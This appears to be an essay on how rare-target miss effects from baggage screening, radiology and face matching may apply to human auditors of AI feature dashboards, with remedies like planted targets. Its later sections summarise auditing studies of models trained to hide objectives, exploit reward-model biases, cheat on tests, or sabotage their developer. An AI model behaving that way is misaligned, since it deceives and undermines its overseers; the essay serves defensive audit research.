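Participants in a simulation know that no real bomb can get past them, so evidence from working airports is more valuable. Airports insert images of fictional threats into the X-rays of real bags, so researchers can calculate a hit rate. Meuter and Lacherez used such data to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. At a slow pace the hit rate was stable, but when screeners judged more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

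In a four-month field study, Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners at one airport to work for up to 60 minutes at a time or to keep to the usual 20. They analyzed the screeners who completed enough sessions, 22 in the 60-minute group and 19 in the 20-minute group. Average hit rates were almost identical, at 85.5% for the longer sessions and 85.7% for the shorter ones. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when the pace was high. At every pace, screeners became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on.

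This pattern counts against boredom as the main cause, because boredom should do the most harm when few bags arrive. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's theory that searchers save effort by speeding up and reporting less. However, they measured pace by the number of images a screener judged per minute, which depends on the screener as well as the queue, so some sessions may have been fast because the screener was already rushing.

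The longer sessions in the experiment lasted about 35 minutes on average, and screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the results don't show that everyone can safely work for an hour. On average, the 15 screeners surveyed said that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes would be ideal. The researchers suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. They also found that differences between screeners explained about 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, pace, date and time of day combined, so choosing and training the right people could matter more than the exact length of a session.

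The 20-minute rule may still be a reasonable precaution, since a missed bomb is much worse than a staffing problem. But the rule is not evidence that detection drops sharply after 20 minutes.

### After a day's work

A reader who copes well with a two-hour session can still do worse after eight hours of work. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and residents (radiologists in training) judge 60 bone examinations before a day of clinical reading and again after it. Half of the examinations showed fractures. Accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Readers also found it harder to focus their eyes and reported more fatigue.

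If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for cases with and without a target, these areas correspond to a d′ of 1.7 before work and 1.5 after it. For a reader with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the hit rate would fall from about 66% to 58%. This drop is a loss of skill, unlike the changes within a session, which are changes in caution.

*Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes eye tracking on some of the images. Late in the day, readers looked at images for longer and took longer to find the fractures, so tired readers were not simply giving up sooner. Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell also found, in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, that readers searching CT scans for lung nodules were less accurate after a day's work.

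Testing the same people before and after work removes differences between readers, but it can't separate the effect of reading images all day from the effects of being awake longer or of the time of day. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, adds that the bone study never tested whether the readers who felt most tired were the ones whose accuracy fell. Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the effect was only about 4%, and that 40 readers were just enough to detect it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, studies from the 1970s and 1980s had conflicting results, and the decline in the bone study was greater among residents than among experienced radiologists.

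Longer shifts may have a larger effect. *Errors in Radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of residents working 12-hour overnight shifts. The residents made 29% of their errors in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly. That could partly reflect how many scans they read in those hours, and they were short of sleep as well as tired from reading. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, a 2024 study of radiographers' first assessments of images, found no significant difference in accuracy between shifts, although the average workload rose by almost half from each shift to the next.

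Short breaks may help, but the evidence comes mostly from other occupations. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects With a Pragmatic Framework* reports improvements among flight crews, judges and data entry workers after breaks of 5 to 10 minutes. Those breaks included food, light exercise or mindfulness, so it is unclear how much a pause alone would help.

### What a reader of feature dashboards probably shares

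How far these results carry over to feature dashboards is again a matter of inference.

The classic vigilance decrement is probably the smallest concern, because a dashboard stays on screen and the auditor decides when to open the next one. However, signs of danger can be subtle and the auditor has to keep several possible dangers in mind, and both conditions make the decrement steeper. A deadline could add a third by imposing a pace. At one minute each, the 10,089 dashboards in the invented review queue would take 168 hours. An auditor who had to finish them in two 40-hour weeks would have less than 30 seconds for each, and would be more like the screeners with a long line of bags.

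A gradual shift toward faster reading and fewer reports seems much more likely, because it appeared in mammography and baggage screening even when people set their own pace. It might reduce the share of targets found more for an auditor than for a mammogram reader. If the two invented reviewers, each with a d′ of 2.0, raise their criteria by 0.2, Reviewer B, who reports on weak evidence, goes from finding about 84% of targets to 79%. Reviewer A, who is already cautious, goes from 50% to 42%. An auditor who expects dangerous features to be rare will probably be more like A.

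Tiredness after a day's work probably affects auditors too, and could affect them more than radiologists, because interpreting twenty passages of text takes more deliberate reasoning than recognizing a fracture. Few auditors can have as much practice with dangerous features as readers in the English screening program have with mammograms, since those readers must judge at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. If residents' accuracy fell more because they were inexperienced, auditors' accuracy should also fall more than that of experienced radiologists.

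The effect of an item's place in the batch will be the hardest to recognize because auditors often read ranked lists, such as the features that rose most during Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training. If an auditor flags fewer features toward the bottom of such a list, those features may be less suspicious, or the auditor may have become stricter about what to flag. Only a queue in random order, or one with planted targets throughout, could distinguish these explanations.

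## Do findings from X-rays and baggage apply to feature dashboards?

No published experiment seems to have measured how often people miss dangerous features on dashboards, or how the miss rate changes as those features become rarer. Any miss rate quoted for auditors therefore comes from another task. Some experiments have used tasks closer to an audit than searching X-rays or baggage, such as handling emails, comparing faces, watching for loosely defined hazards and checking an AI's code. A few auditors have also examined models in which other researchers had hidden something, so the right answer was known.

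### Reading for minutes instead of looking for seconds

Volunteers in search experiments often answer within three seconds, while an auditor may spend a minute or more on a dashboard. The extra time should prevent most accidental presses of the wrong key, which explained many of the misses in Fleck and Mitroff's tool-search experiment. It probably does less to prevent misses with other causes.

Face matching is a good test of whether people miss rare targets because they give up the search early. Participants see a face next to an ID card and decide, usually with no time limit, whether both show the same person. With only two faces to look at, giving up early can't explain much. Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed 25% of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only 10% were (cited in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition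 assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*). In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) report that the errors persisted when researchers warned participants after mistakes, told them to deliberate and let them reconsider.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help either. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested 24 people who had checked ID cards professionally for at least a year and 54 who had not. Both groups accepted more fake IDs when fakes were rare.

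Not every study of faces agrees. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two that found no significant difference in performance. One, by Bindemann and colleagues, compared people who had seen 24 mismatches in 49 pairs with people who had seen none, and tested both groups on a final mismatch. The group that had seen mismatches did worse, but the final pair looked much more alike than the earlier mismatches, so that group may have learned to expect obvious ones.

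Emails are closer to dashboards because they consist of text. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people a simulated office job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell with the logarithm of prevalence, as it did in the phone game. At 1%, each person received only three attacks, so individual results are very rough. The participants also had clerical work to do, whereas an auditor's only job is to look for danger.

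The more attacks an automatic filter stops, the rarer the remaining ones become, and the more likely a person is to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox." The filter in the invented audit has the opposite effect, because it removes harmless features and so makes dangerous ones more common in the queue. But if safety training removes most dangerous features from a model, the auditor may become more likely to miss those that are left.

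Content moderators might be an even better comparison, since they read text and apply a written policy, but no experiment seems to have varied how rare violations are for them. The problem does arise when people label data for AI. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) is about people who label rare blood cells.

### A category without clear edges

Baggage screeners know what a gun is, but two auditors could read the same dashboard about exaggerated marketing claims and disagree about whether it shows a danger. This ambiguity should increase misses however common targets are, because reviewers who are unsure what counts as a target are worse at telling targets from other items (in signal detection terms, they have a lower d′).

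A lower d′ also worsens the effect of rarity. The criterion that maximizes correct answers is inversely proportional to d′, so at a prevalence of 1%, halving d′ from 2 to 1 raises that criterion from 2.3 to 4.6. The share of targets missed then rises from about 90% to nearly 100%. People don't follow this formula closely, but it shows why someone with weak evidence and a strong expectation of finding nothing might never report anything.

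The face experiments fit this to some extent. When Weatherford and colleagues used two photographs from the same day, making mismatches rare changed how readily people called a pair a mismatch but left their ability to tell matches from mismatches (d′) about the same. When the photographs were taken at least six months apart, so that even two photographs of the same person looked different, rarity also reduced d′. The comparison is loose because mismatches were also rarer in the six-month experiments (10% instead of 20%).

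The best evidence on loosely defined dangers comes from driving. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, meaning anything that would require a driver to respond. Participants saw examples, such as animals and sudden braking, but knew that hazards could take other forms. They missed more than twice as many hazards when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did. Neither warning people about the effect nor letting them correct their answers removed it. A varied, open-ended target therefore does not prevent the low-prevalence effect, at least when people have to judge at a glance.

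### Learning only about false alarms

A screener can open a suspicious bag, and a radiologist can order a biopsy. An auditor can have a suspicious feature tested by steering, but a feature that has no effect in those tests might still matter in other situations. Without reliable feedback on their suspicions, auditors get little chance to learn what dangerous features look like, so they will probably miss more of them.

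Without known answers, auditors also get no feedback, which could instead lower the miss rate. Experiments with feedback after every answer tend to find larger shifts toward not reporting a target, so Caruso and colleagues warn that these experiments may overestimate the low-prevalence effect in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right. Kosovicheva and colleagues ran two more versions of their task, one with no feedback on individual answers and one that reported only missed hazards. They concluded that the effect depended on feedback after each answer.

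In the face experiments, rarity had no significant effect on errors among people who received no feedback. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in each experiment with such a group, Weatherford and colleagues divided 83 or 85 students among nine combinations of prevalence and feedback, leaving about nine people in each. Where mismatches were rare, each person saw only ten of them. In the experiment with the most varied photographs, people without feedback did shift their criterion when mismatches were rare.

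Auditors may still get some feedback. Weatherford and colleagues point out that someone who checks IDs will find out if they reject a genuine one, because the owner can produce other documents. If they accept a fake, they will probably never see that person again. An auditor is in much the same position. In the invented review queue, the reader flags 1,072 features. If colleagues investigate all of them and report back, the reader learns about 1,000 false alarms and 72 hits, but nothing about the 18 dangerous features left unflagged.

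Feedback like this should make a reader more cautious about flagging. Nobody in these experiments received exactly this kind of feedback, but two results point in that direction. Students who were told only of their errors, and of all of them, missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, while drivers who were told only of their misses did not show this effect. A lead auditor who reports every wasted investigation to the reviewers could therefore unintentionally raise the miss rate.

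### Seeing the evidence and drawing the wrong conclusion

A baggage screener has to decide whether a gun is present, but an auditor also has to judge whether a feature is dangerous, which depends on how the model uses it. A feature for trafficking, for example, can help the model refuse a request. An auditor can therefore read every passage on a dashboard, describe the feature correctly and still misjudge it. Such errors should add misses at every prevalence, and spending longer on the dashboard wouldn't prevent them if it doesn't show what the feature does.

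People who check an AI's code make mistakes of this kind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the rest. People often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

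The experiment suggests that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the experiment did not vary how rare defects were. Still, coders get an occasional reminder when a test fails, while dashboard users get none because dashboards never visibly fail.

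AI auditors can also overlook the meaning of evidence they have seen. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, with various tools for finding hidden behaviors in other models. One of those models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the test cases. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, where the features directly named the subject of the hidden behavior.

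Automated labels could make such misjudgments more common. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a trial in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed unfairly harsh grades. The teachers were more likely to accept a grade if an AI had given it than if another teacher had. An auditor might similarly accept a bland automated label that they would question if a colleague had written it. However, the teachers were not looking for anything rare, and auditors know that labels can be wrong.

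### Audits in which somebody knew the answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested human auditors directly. One group of researchers trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to keep this objective hidden. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it.

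The teams' methods included behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The game is therefore weak evidence of how well people do with dashboards alone.

The result is even weaker evidence about rare dangers. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). The teams also knew there was something to find, so they had reason to keep searching and to take weak evidence seriously. Without a harmless model for comparison, a team that suspected a hidden objective in every model would have looked just as good, and nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate, d′ or criterion from the result.

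In a later game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five, and one experienced human auditor had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each benign model.

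The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, the agent almost always pointed out the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The ranking of Claude Sonnet 4.5's features, which averaged over tokens, had the same weakness.

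This is good evidence that a person can add something to an automated audit, but the conditions were favorable. The saboteur models had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor read transcripts of the models' actions instead of dashboards, and three of the five models were saboteurs.

That last point affects how convincing the same evidence would be in a real audit. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking a model is 50% likely to be a saboteur and ends at 97%. The evidence has multiplied the odds by about 32. An auditor who started at 1%, because saboteurs are rare, would end at only about 25% after seeing the same evidence. An explicit confession should convince almost anyone, whatever probability they started with. But when the signs are subtler, an auditor's success in a game probably overstates how often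 they would raise the alarm in ordinary work.

Human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI agents for larger samples. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent solved the game designed by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic notes that some of the agents' failures resemble those of human auditors but others, such as losing track during a long investigation, do not. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate a human hit rate.

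### The case against transfer

A skeptic could argue that the low-prevalence effect is specific to tasks in which people make hundreds of quick decisions and hear after each one whether they were right. Auditors work slowly, are looking for trouble and rarely find out whether they were right. When researchers removed the feedback in the driving and face-matching tasks, much of the effect disappeared. On this view, the 30% miss rates from the laboratory can't tell us how often auditors miss rare targets.

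The skeptic could add that an auditor doesn't have to find every dangerous feature. The purpose of an audit is to decide whether the model is safe, and one real find may be enough to stop its release. If a queue contains k dangerous features and the auditor finds each with probability h, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

If an auditor has a 30% chance of spotting each of ten dangerous features, and each detection is independent, the chance of spotting at least one is 97%. The auditor could miss most of the features and still reach the right verdict.

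The second argument is better, but it depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that misses are independent. If all ten features have dull labels, or belong to a kind of danger that nobody asked about, the auditor is likely to miss them together, as most of the radiologists looking for lung nodules missed the breast tumor. The second is that flagging a feature counts as finding it. In the invented queue, 14 of every 15 flags are false alarms, so somebody still has to recognize the real one. The formula also doesn't help if the model has only one dangerous feature.

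The breast clinic results seriously weaken the skeptic's argument about feedback, because radiologists there seldom got quick feedback and still missed far more cancers than in the laboratory. Like those radiologists, auditors expect targets to be rare, and they may hear mainly about their false alarms. They will probably be too reluctant to report targets, although no one can say by how much.

### When auditors might report too much

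Auditors who get no feedback may instead do the opposite and widen their idea of danger, as people did with blue dots. Caruso and colleagues mention an experiment by Wolfe in which people classified skin lesions. As targets became rarer, people who got feedback became more cautious about reporting them, while those who got none became significantly more willing to report them, though the widening of the category was weak.

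An audit could produce the same conditions if reviewers train on a set where half the features are dangerous and then move on to a queue where fewer than 1% are. Because they are used to reporting often, they may start to see features that represent sarcasm or aggressive marketing as dangerous.

This would catch some additional targets but raise many more false alarms. Suppose the reader of the invented queue becomes more willing to flag features, and the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15% while d′ stays the same. The hit rate then rises from 80% to 86%. The reader finds five or six more dangerous features and raises 500 more false alarms. Investigators would have about 1,580 flags to check instead of 1,072, and the share that were real dangers would fall from 7% to 5%, giving them more reason to dismiss each flag.

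## Which changes to the reviewer's task reduce misses?

A reviewer can miss fewer targets by lowering the criterion, which means flagging items more readily, or by getting better at telling targets from harmless items, which raises d′. In the invented queue, lowering the criterion led the reader to find five or six more targets but added about 500 false alarms. Raising the reader's d′ from 2.1 to 2.4 instead would have produced the same gain with no additional false alarms. Psychologists have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and several of those that reduce misses work mainly by lowering the criterion.

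### Many failures and one success

People tend to give up sooner when they search for rare targets, but making them wait before they could answer did not stop them from missing rare targets more often in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007).

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes other remedies that failed. Two teams used eye trackers to show searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but the searchers were no more thorough and the low-prevalence effect was as large as before. Showing half of each display at a time didn't help either. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015), people who were filmed found more targets overall, but the prevalence effect was as large for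 them as for people who weren't filmed. Filming might still be useful in an audit, since a remedy that helps at every prevalence also helps when targets are rare.

Wolfe's team also tried adding a second, common target to give searchers more to find. Putting a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of them. In similar work, a common tool did help people find a rarer tool, so the common target apparently has to resemble the rare one.

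The team's one success was to insert short bursts of frequent targets. People looked for guns and knives in simulated baggage, with a weapon in 2% of the bags and no feedback. Occasionally they got a run of bags in which half contained a weapon, and they were told after each one whether they had been right. They then missed fewer of the rare weapons. Caruso and colleagues attribute the improvement to a lower criterion. Because the searchers got feedback only during the bursts, they used the bursts to estimate how common weapons were, and so expected more than there were.

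The effect of a burst of frequent targets continues after the burst ends, but nobody knows for how long. In the earlier experiment with newly trained airport officers, threats were common in only the fourth of five sets of bags. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers' better detection carried over to the last set, when threats were rare again. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge images of skin lesions in blocks of 80, with melanoma in 50% or 20% of the images. After a block with many melanomas and full feedback, people were more willing to report melanoma in the next block.

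Wolfe found the shift in both halves of the next block. Earlier search experiments had suggested that people base their criterion on the last two or three dozen items, which would have made the shift fade before the block ended. At a minute per dashboard, an auditor would take an hour and twenty minutes to review 80 items. An effect that lasts that long is useful, but the result doesn't show that the effect of one morning burst would last all day.

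### Planted targets

Airports already mix known targets into screeners' ordinary work. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. Many countries require TIP, mainly to train screeners and check how well each one performs. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

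TIP may also improve detection directly. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted TIP early may differ from the rest in other ways, and the United States treats its TIP results as security-sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check.

Becker and colleagues therefore tested planted targets in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Half of the students saw these in a single burst, with a T in 50% of them. The other students saw them scattered through the block, with a T in all 50. Both groups found significantly more of the ordinary targets than in a block without added displays,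 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattered targets worked about as well as a burst.

The added targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to about 17% when they came in a burst and to 25% when they were scattered. Raising the share from 0.9% to 25% in the invented review queue would mean planting more than 3,200 dangerous dashboards.

#### Only the planted kind benefits

In the next experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers again added 50 displays with feedback and varied how many of them showed each letter. The middle column below shows how common a letter was in the whole block, including the added displays. The last column shows the average gain in hit rate, in standard deviations.

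| Share of planted targets showing the letter | Letter's prevalence in the whole block | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Detection did not improve for the letter that the researchers never planted. The added displays had made that letter slightly rarer, from 10% of displays to 7.5%.

Eye tracking helped to explain why. Thirty-two people searched larger displays, with 80% of the planted targets showing one letter and 20% the other. Their overall hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, mostly because the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They looked first at objects resembling the frequently planted letter, a preference that lasted for about the first twelve objects in a display, but they didn't inspect more objects before giving up.

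Another 81 people did a similar task, some with feedback on the planted targets and some without. Both groups got better at finding the frequently planted letter, so people benefit mainly from seeing more targets of that kind. Only the group with feedback got better at finding the rarely planted letter, and only slightly. Becker and colleagues recommend feedback anyway, because without it a planted target that searchers miss can't change what they expect.

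They interpret the benefit as better discrimination, because hits rose without a detectable rise in false alarms. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a small rise in false alarms. If false alarms started at 1%, a rise to 1.8% would be enough for a lower criterion alone to explain the gain in hits from 68% to 76%. The eye movements support their view better, since people looked in more useful places.

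Letters are an extreme case, because a T and an O have no features in common. In the 2007 baggage experiment, people improved even though the guns and knives in the bursts were different from those in the rest of the task. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting guns, knives and bombs might make people more alert to weapons in general, but nobody has shown this. For medical images, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known targets gave no improvement over having two people screen each case.

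In an audit, planted examples could make reviewers better at finding only the kinds of danger the organizers thought of. If all the planted dashboards show a model cheating on tests, reviewers will probably notice more cheating, but they won't get better at noticing a feature for hiding information from users and may even pay less attention to it. Organizers can plant a wide range of dangers, but that range will still leave out any that nobody has imagined.

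### Picking the most suspicious item

Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asked people to choose the object in each display that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. The usual instructions ask whether a target is present. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, the low-prevalence effect appeared under the usual instructions but was undetectable under the new ones. The method required no training.

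However, people choose an object in every display, including the great majority with no target, so an airport using this method would search every bag. In 2025, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the object they had chosen was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned in that second decision.

The method might suit auditors better than airports. Suppose a reviewer gets the invented queue in batches of 12 dashboards and picks the most worrying one from each. That produces 841 picks, fewer than the 1,072 flags in the original example. With 90 dangerous features in random order, about 86 batches would contain at least one. If the reviewer always picked correctly, about 10% of the picks would be dangerous, compared with 0.9% of the queue. Somebody would still have to judge the picks and would probably be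 too cautious about flagging them, but dangerous features would be much less rare than in the full queue. Nobody has tested this with dashboards, and comparing twelve pages of text is much harder than comparing twelve letters.

### Rewards, bad news and pledges

Rewarding people more for finding rare targets helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for any of three targets, which made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the targets shown. They had to answer within a second to earn points toward a lottery. One group of 36 earned the most points for the rarest target and the fewest for the most common, while another group of 36 earned the same for all three. Both groups missed the rarest target most often, but the gap in misses between the rarest and most common targets was smaller in the first group.

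The gain on the rarest target was modest and could be chance. According to the fitted models, a typical person missed about 20% of the rarest targets with unequal rewards and 24% with equal ones. Misses of the most common target rose from about 8% with equal rewards to 10% with unequal ones, so some of the narrowing of the gap between rare and common targets came from people neglecting the common target. A target was also present in half of all displays, so the experiment did not test what happens when an auditor sees nothing dangerous for hours. In an earlier experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues, paying people for correct answers and penalizing misses improved the detection of rare targets, but Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite two other experiments with contradictory findings.

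Audit organizers also have trouble deciding what to reward, because a reviewer's flag may take weeks to investigate and a miss may never be discovered. They could promptly reward reviewers only for finding planted targets.

In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tried to motivate people without money. Each experiment had 20 people per group, none with medical training, and each person searched 500 displays, 4% of which contained a target. The table gives the difference from a comparison group, in standard deviations.

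| What the researchers did | Images | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told people they missed about 40% of cancers and most people missed 20% | Mammograms | Down 1.6 | Up 1.3 |
| Told them this and that they raised too many false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | Up 1.0 |
| Had them sign a pledge to do their best | Letters | Down 0.8 | No reliable change |
| Had them sign the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
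| Had them read about the harm of missed cancers | Mammograms | Down 0.9 | No reliable change |

The miss rates in the feedback were invented, and every participant in a group saw the same figures. Bad news made people report a target on weaker evidence and take longer before deciding that a mammogram was clear, but their d′ did not change. Good news, a miss rate of about 16%, had no effect on misses or false alarms. People who got the bad news also rated their own effort and motivation lowest, so using this method for months might lower a team's morale.

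People who were told that they missed too many targets and raised too many false alarms raised more false alarms than the comparison group. Their misses may have fallen somewhat, but by too little to detect with 40 participants.

The pledge is the most attractive result in the table because it raised d′, but it is also one of the least certain. Before signing, people read a statement about cancer and airport weapons that the comparison group never saw, so signing itself may have had no effect. The pledge also didn't help with mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people looking for cancer are already motivated, but the text about missed cancers still reduced misses by lowering the criterion. Auditors who chose a career in AI safety may have less room for improvement than students do.

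### Probabilities instead of yes or no

All of these methods try to change how the reviewer behaves. Another approach is to record how suspicious the reviewer was and set the cutoff afterward. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who label medical images for training AI systems. They judged whether a white blood cell was a blast cell, which can indicate cancer.

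Their first study reanalyzed data from students who judged 300 images. Thirty-nine students worked through blocks with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. Another 57 saw blocks with 50% blasts, then blocks with either 10% or 90%. The researchers told students the share of blasts before each block and gave no feedback during the main task. Misses still rose as blasts became rarer.

At 10% prevalence, the average student missed 51% of the blasts. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, although voting reduced misses at every other prevalence. If each person finds a target with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three finds it with probability

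p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers each detect a target independently with probability p, the chance that a majority detects it is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. When rarity causes most reviewers to miss a target, adding more votes therefore makes the majority more likely to miss it.

#### The field experiment

The second study had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labeling images. Two-thirds of the images they saw came from a set of 750, of which 20% were blasts, and they got no feedback on these. The rest came from a separate set. Participants got feedback on these images, and their answers to them decided who won the prizes. For about half of the participants, 20% of the feedback images were blasts, and for the others 50% were. Within each group, some people answered yes or no and others moved a slider to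 give the probability that the cell was a blast.

When half of the images with feedback showed blasts, people missed fewer blasts among the images without feedback but raised more false alarms. The result with bursts was similar, and in both cases people had shifted their criterion toward the prevalence among the items with feedback.

Epping and colleagues then corrected the probabilities. People can be systematically too low or too high, and the images with known answers reveal by how much. If p is the stated probability, the corrected probability q comes from

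ln[q / (1 − q)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The constant β moves all the answers up or down, and α stretches them away from 50% or pulls them toward it. The researchers first fitted both constants separately for each person. They then averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image, and fitted the constants again to the averages. They counted an image as a blast if the result was above 50%. These are the approximate results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts:

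| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, before correction | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | 55% | below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individuals' judgments made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues note that each person had seen few images with known answers, so the corrections could be unstable and too large. But even a perfect correction would increase misses here, because when only one cell in five is a blast and a person can't distinguish blasts from other cells very well, the accurate probability is below 50% for many true blasts. Based on the error rates, the correction raised the criterion from about 0.4 to 1.1, close to the 0.9 that would maximize correct answers at this prevalence.

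Correcting the group's average solved this problem. Nine people together know more than any one of them, but if they all answer cautiously, their average is cautious too. About 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. With invented constants of α = 3 and β = 2.8, the formula turns an average of 36% into about 75% and an average of 10% into about 2%.

The formula changes the numbers attached to the images but not their order. With these invented constants, a cutoff of 50% on the corrected value is the same as a cutoff of 28% on the original average. The group correction is therefore a way to find a lower cutoff, and it doesn't make anyone better at recognizing blasts. The slider may do more, because it preserves the difference between "almost certainly harmless" and "probably harmless," which a "no" doesn't record. Even without correction, averaging nine probabilities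 led to far fewer missed blasts than counting nine yes-or-no votes.

The improvement carried over to neural networks trained on the labels. Networks trained on the corrected group labels missed the fewest blasts, while those trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24%. An automated filter trained on a laboratory's reviewer decisions will probably reproduce some of the reviewers' reluctance.

The drop from 28% to 9% is impressive but not a reliable guide to what an audit would achieve. A prevalence of 20% is more than twenty times that of the invented queue. The correction also relied on a pool of 116 blasts that experts had already identified, whereas an auditor may have fewer than ten confirmed dangerous features. If those were easier to recognize than the unknown ones, the correction would be wrong for the features the audit is meant to find. Two of the researchers, Epping and Duhaime, are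 affiliated with Centaur Labs, the labeling company behind DiagnosUs, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

### Who gets better at finding targets?

Bursts, balanced feedback, exaggerated miss rates and reminders of what is at stake mostly lower the criterion. So does group recalibration, which adjusts the cutoff after people have answered. An organization using any of these methods has to decide how many false alarms it can investigate. Planted targets probably improve discrimination for the kind of target planted, and the pledge may have improved it for letters. Reviewers who start by choosing the most suspicious item don't need a cutoff until the second step. It's unclear whether the reward experiment changed the criterion or discrimination, because its three targets shared the same target-free displays.

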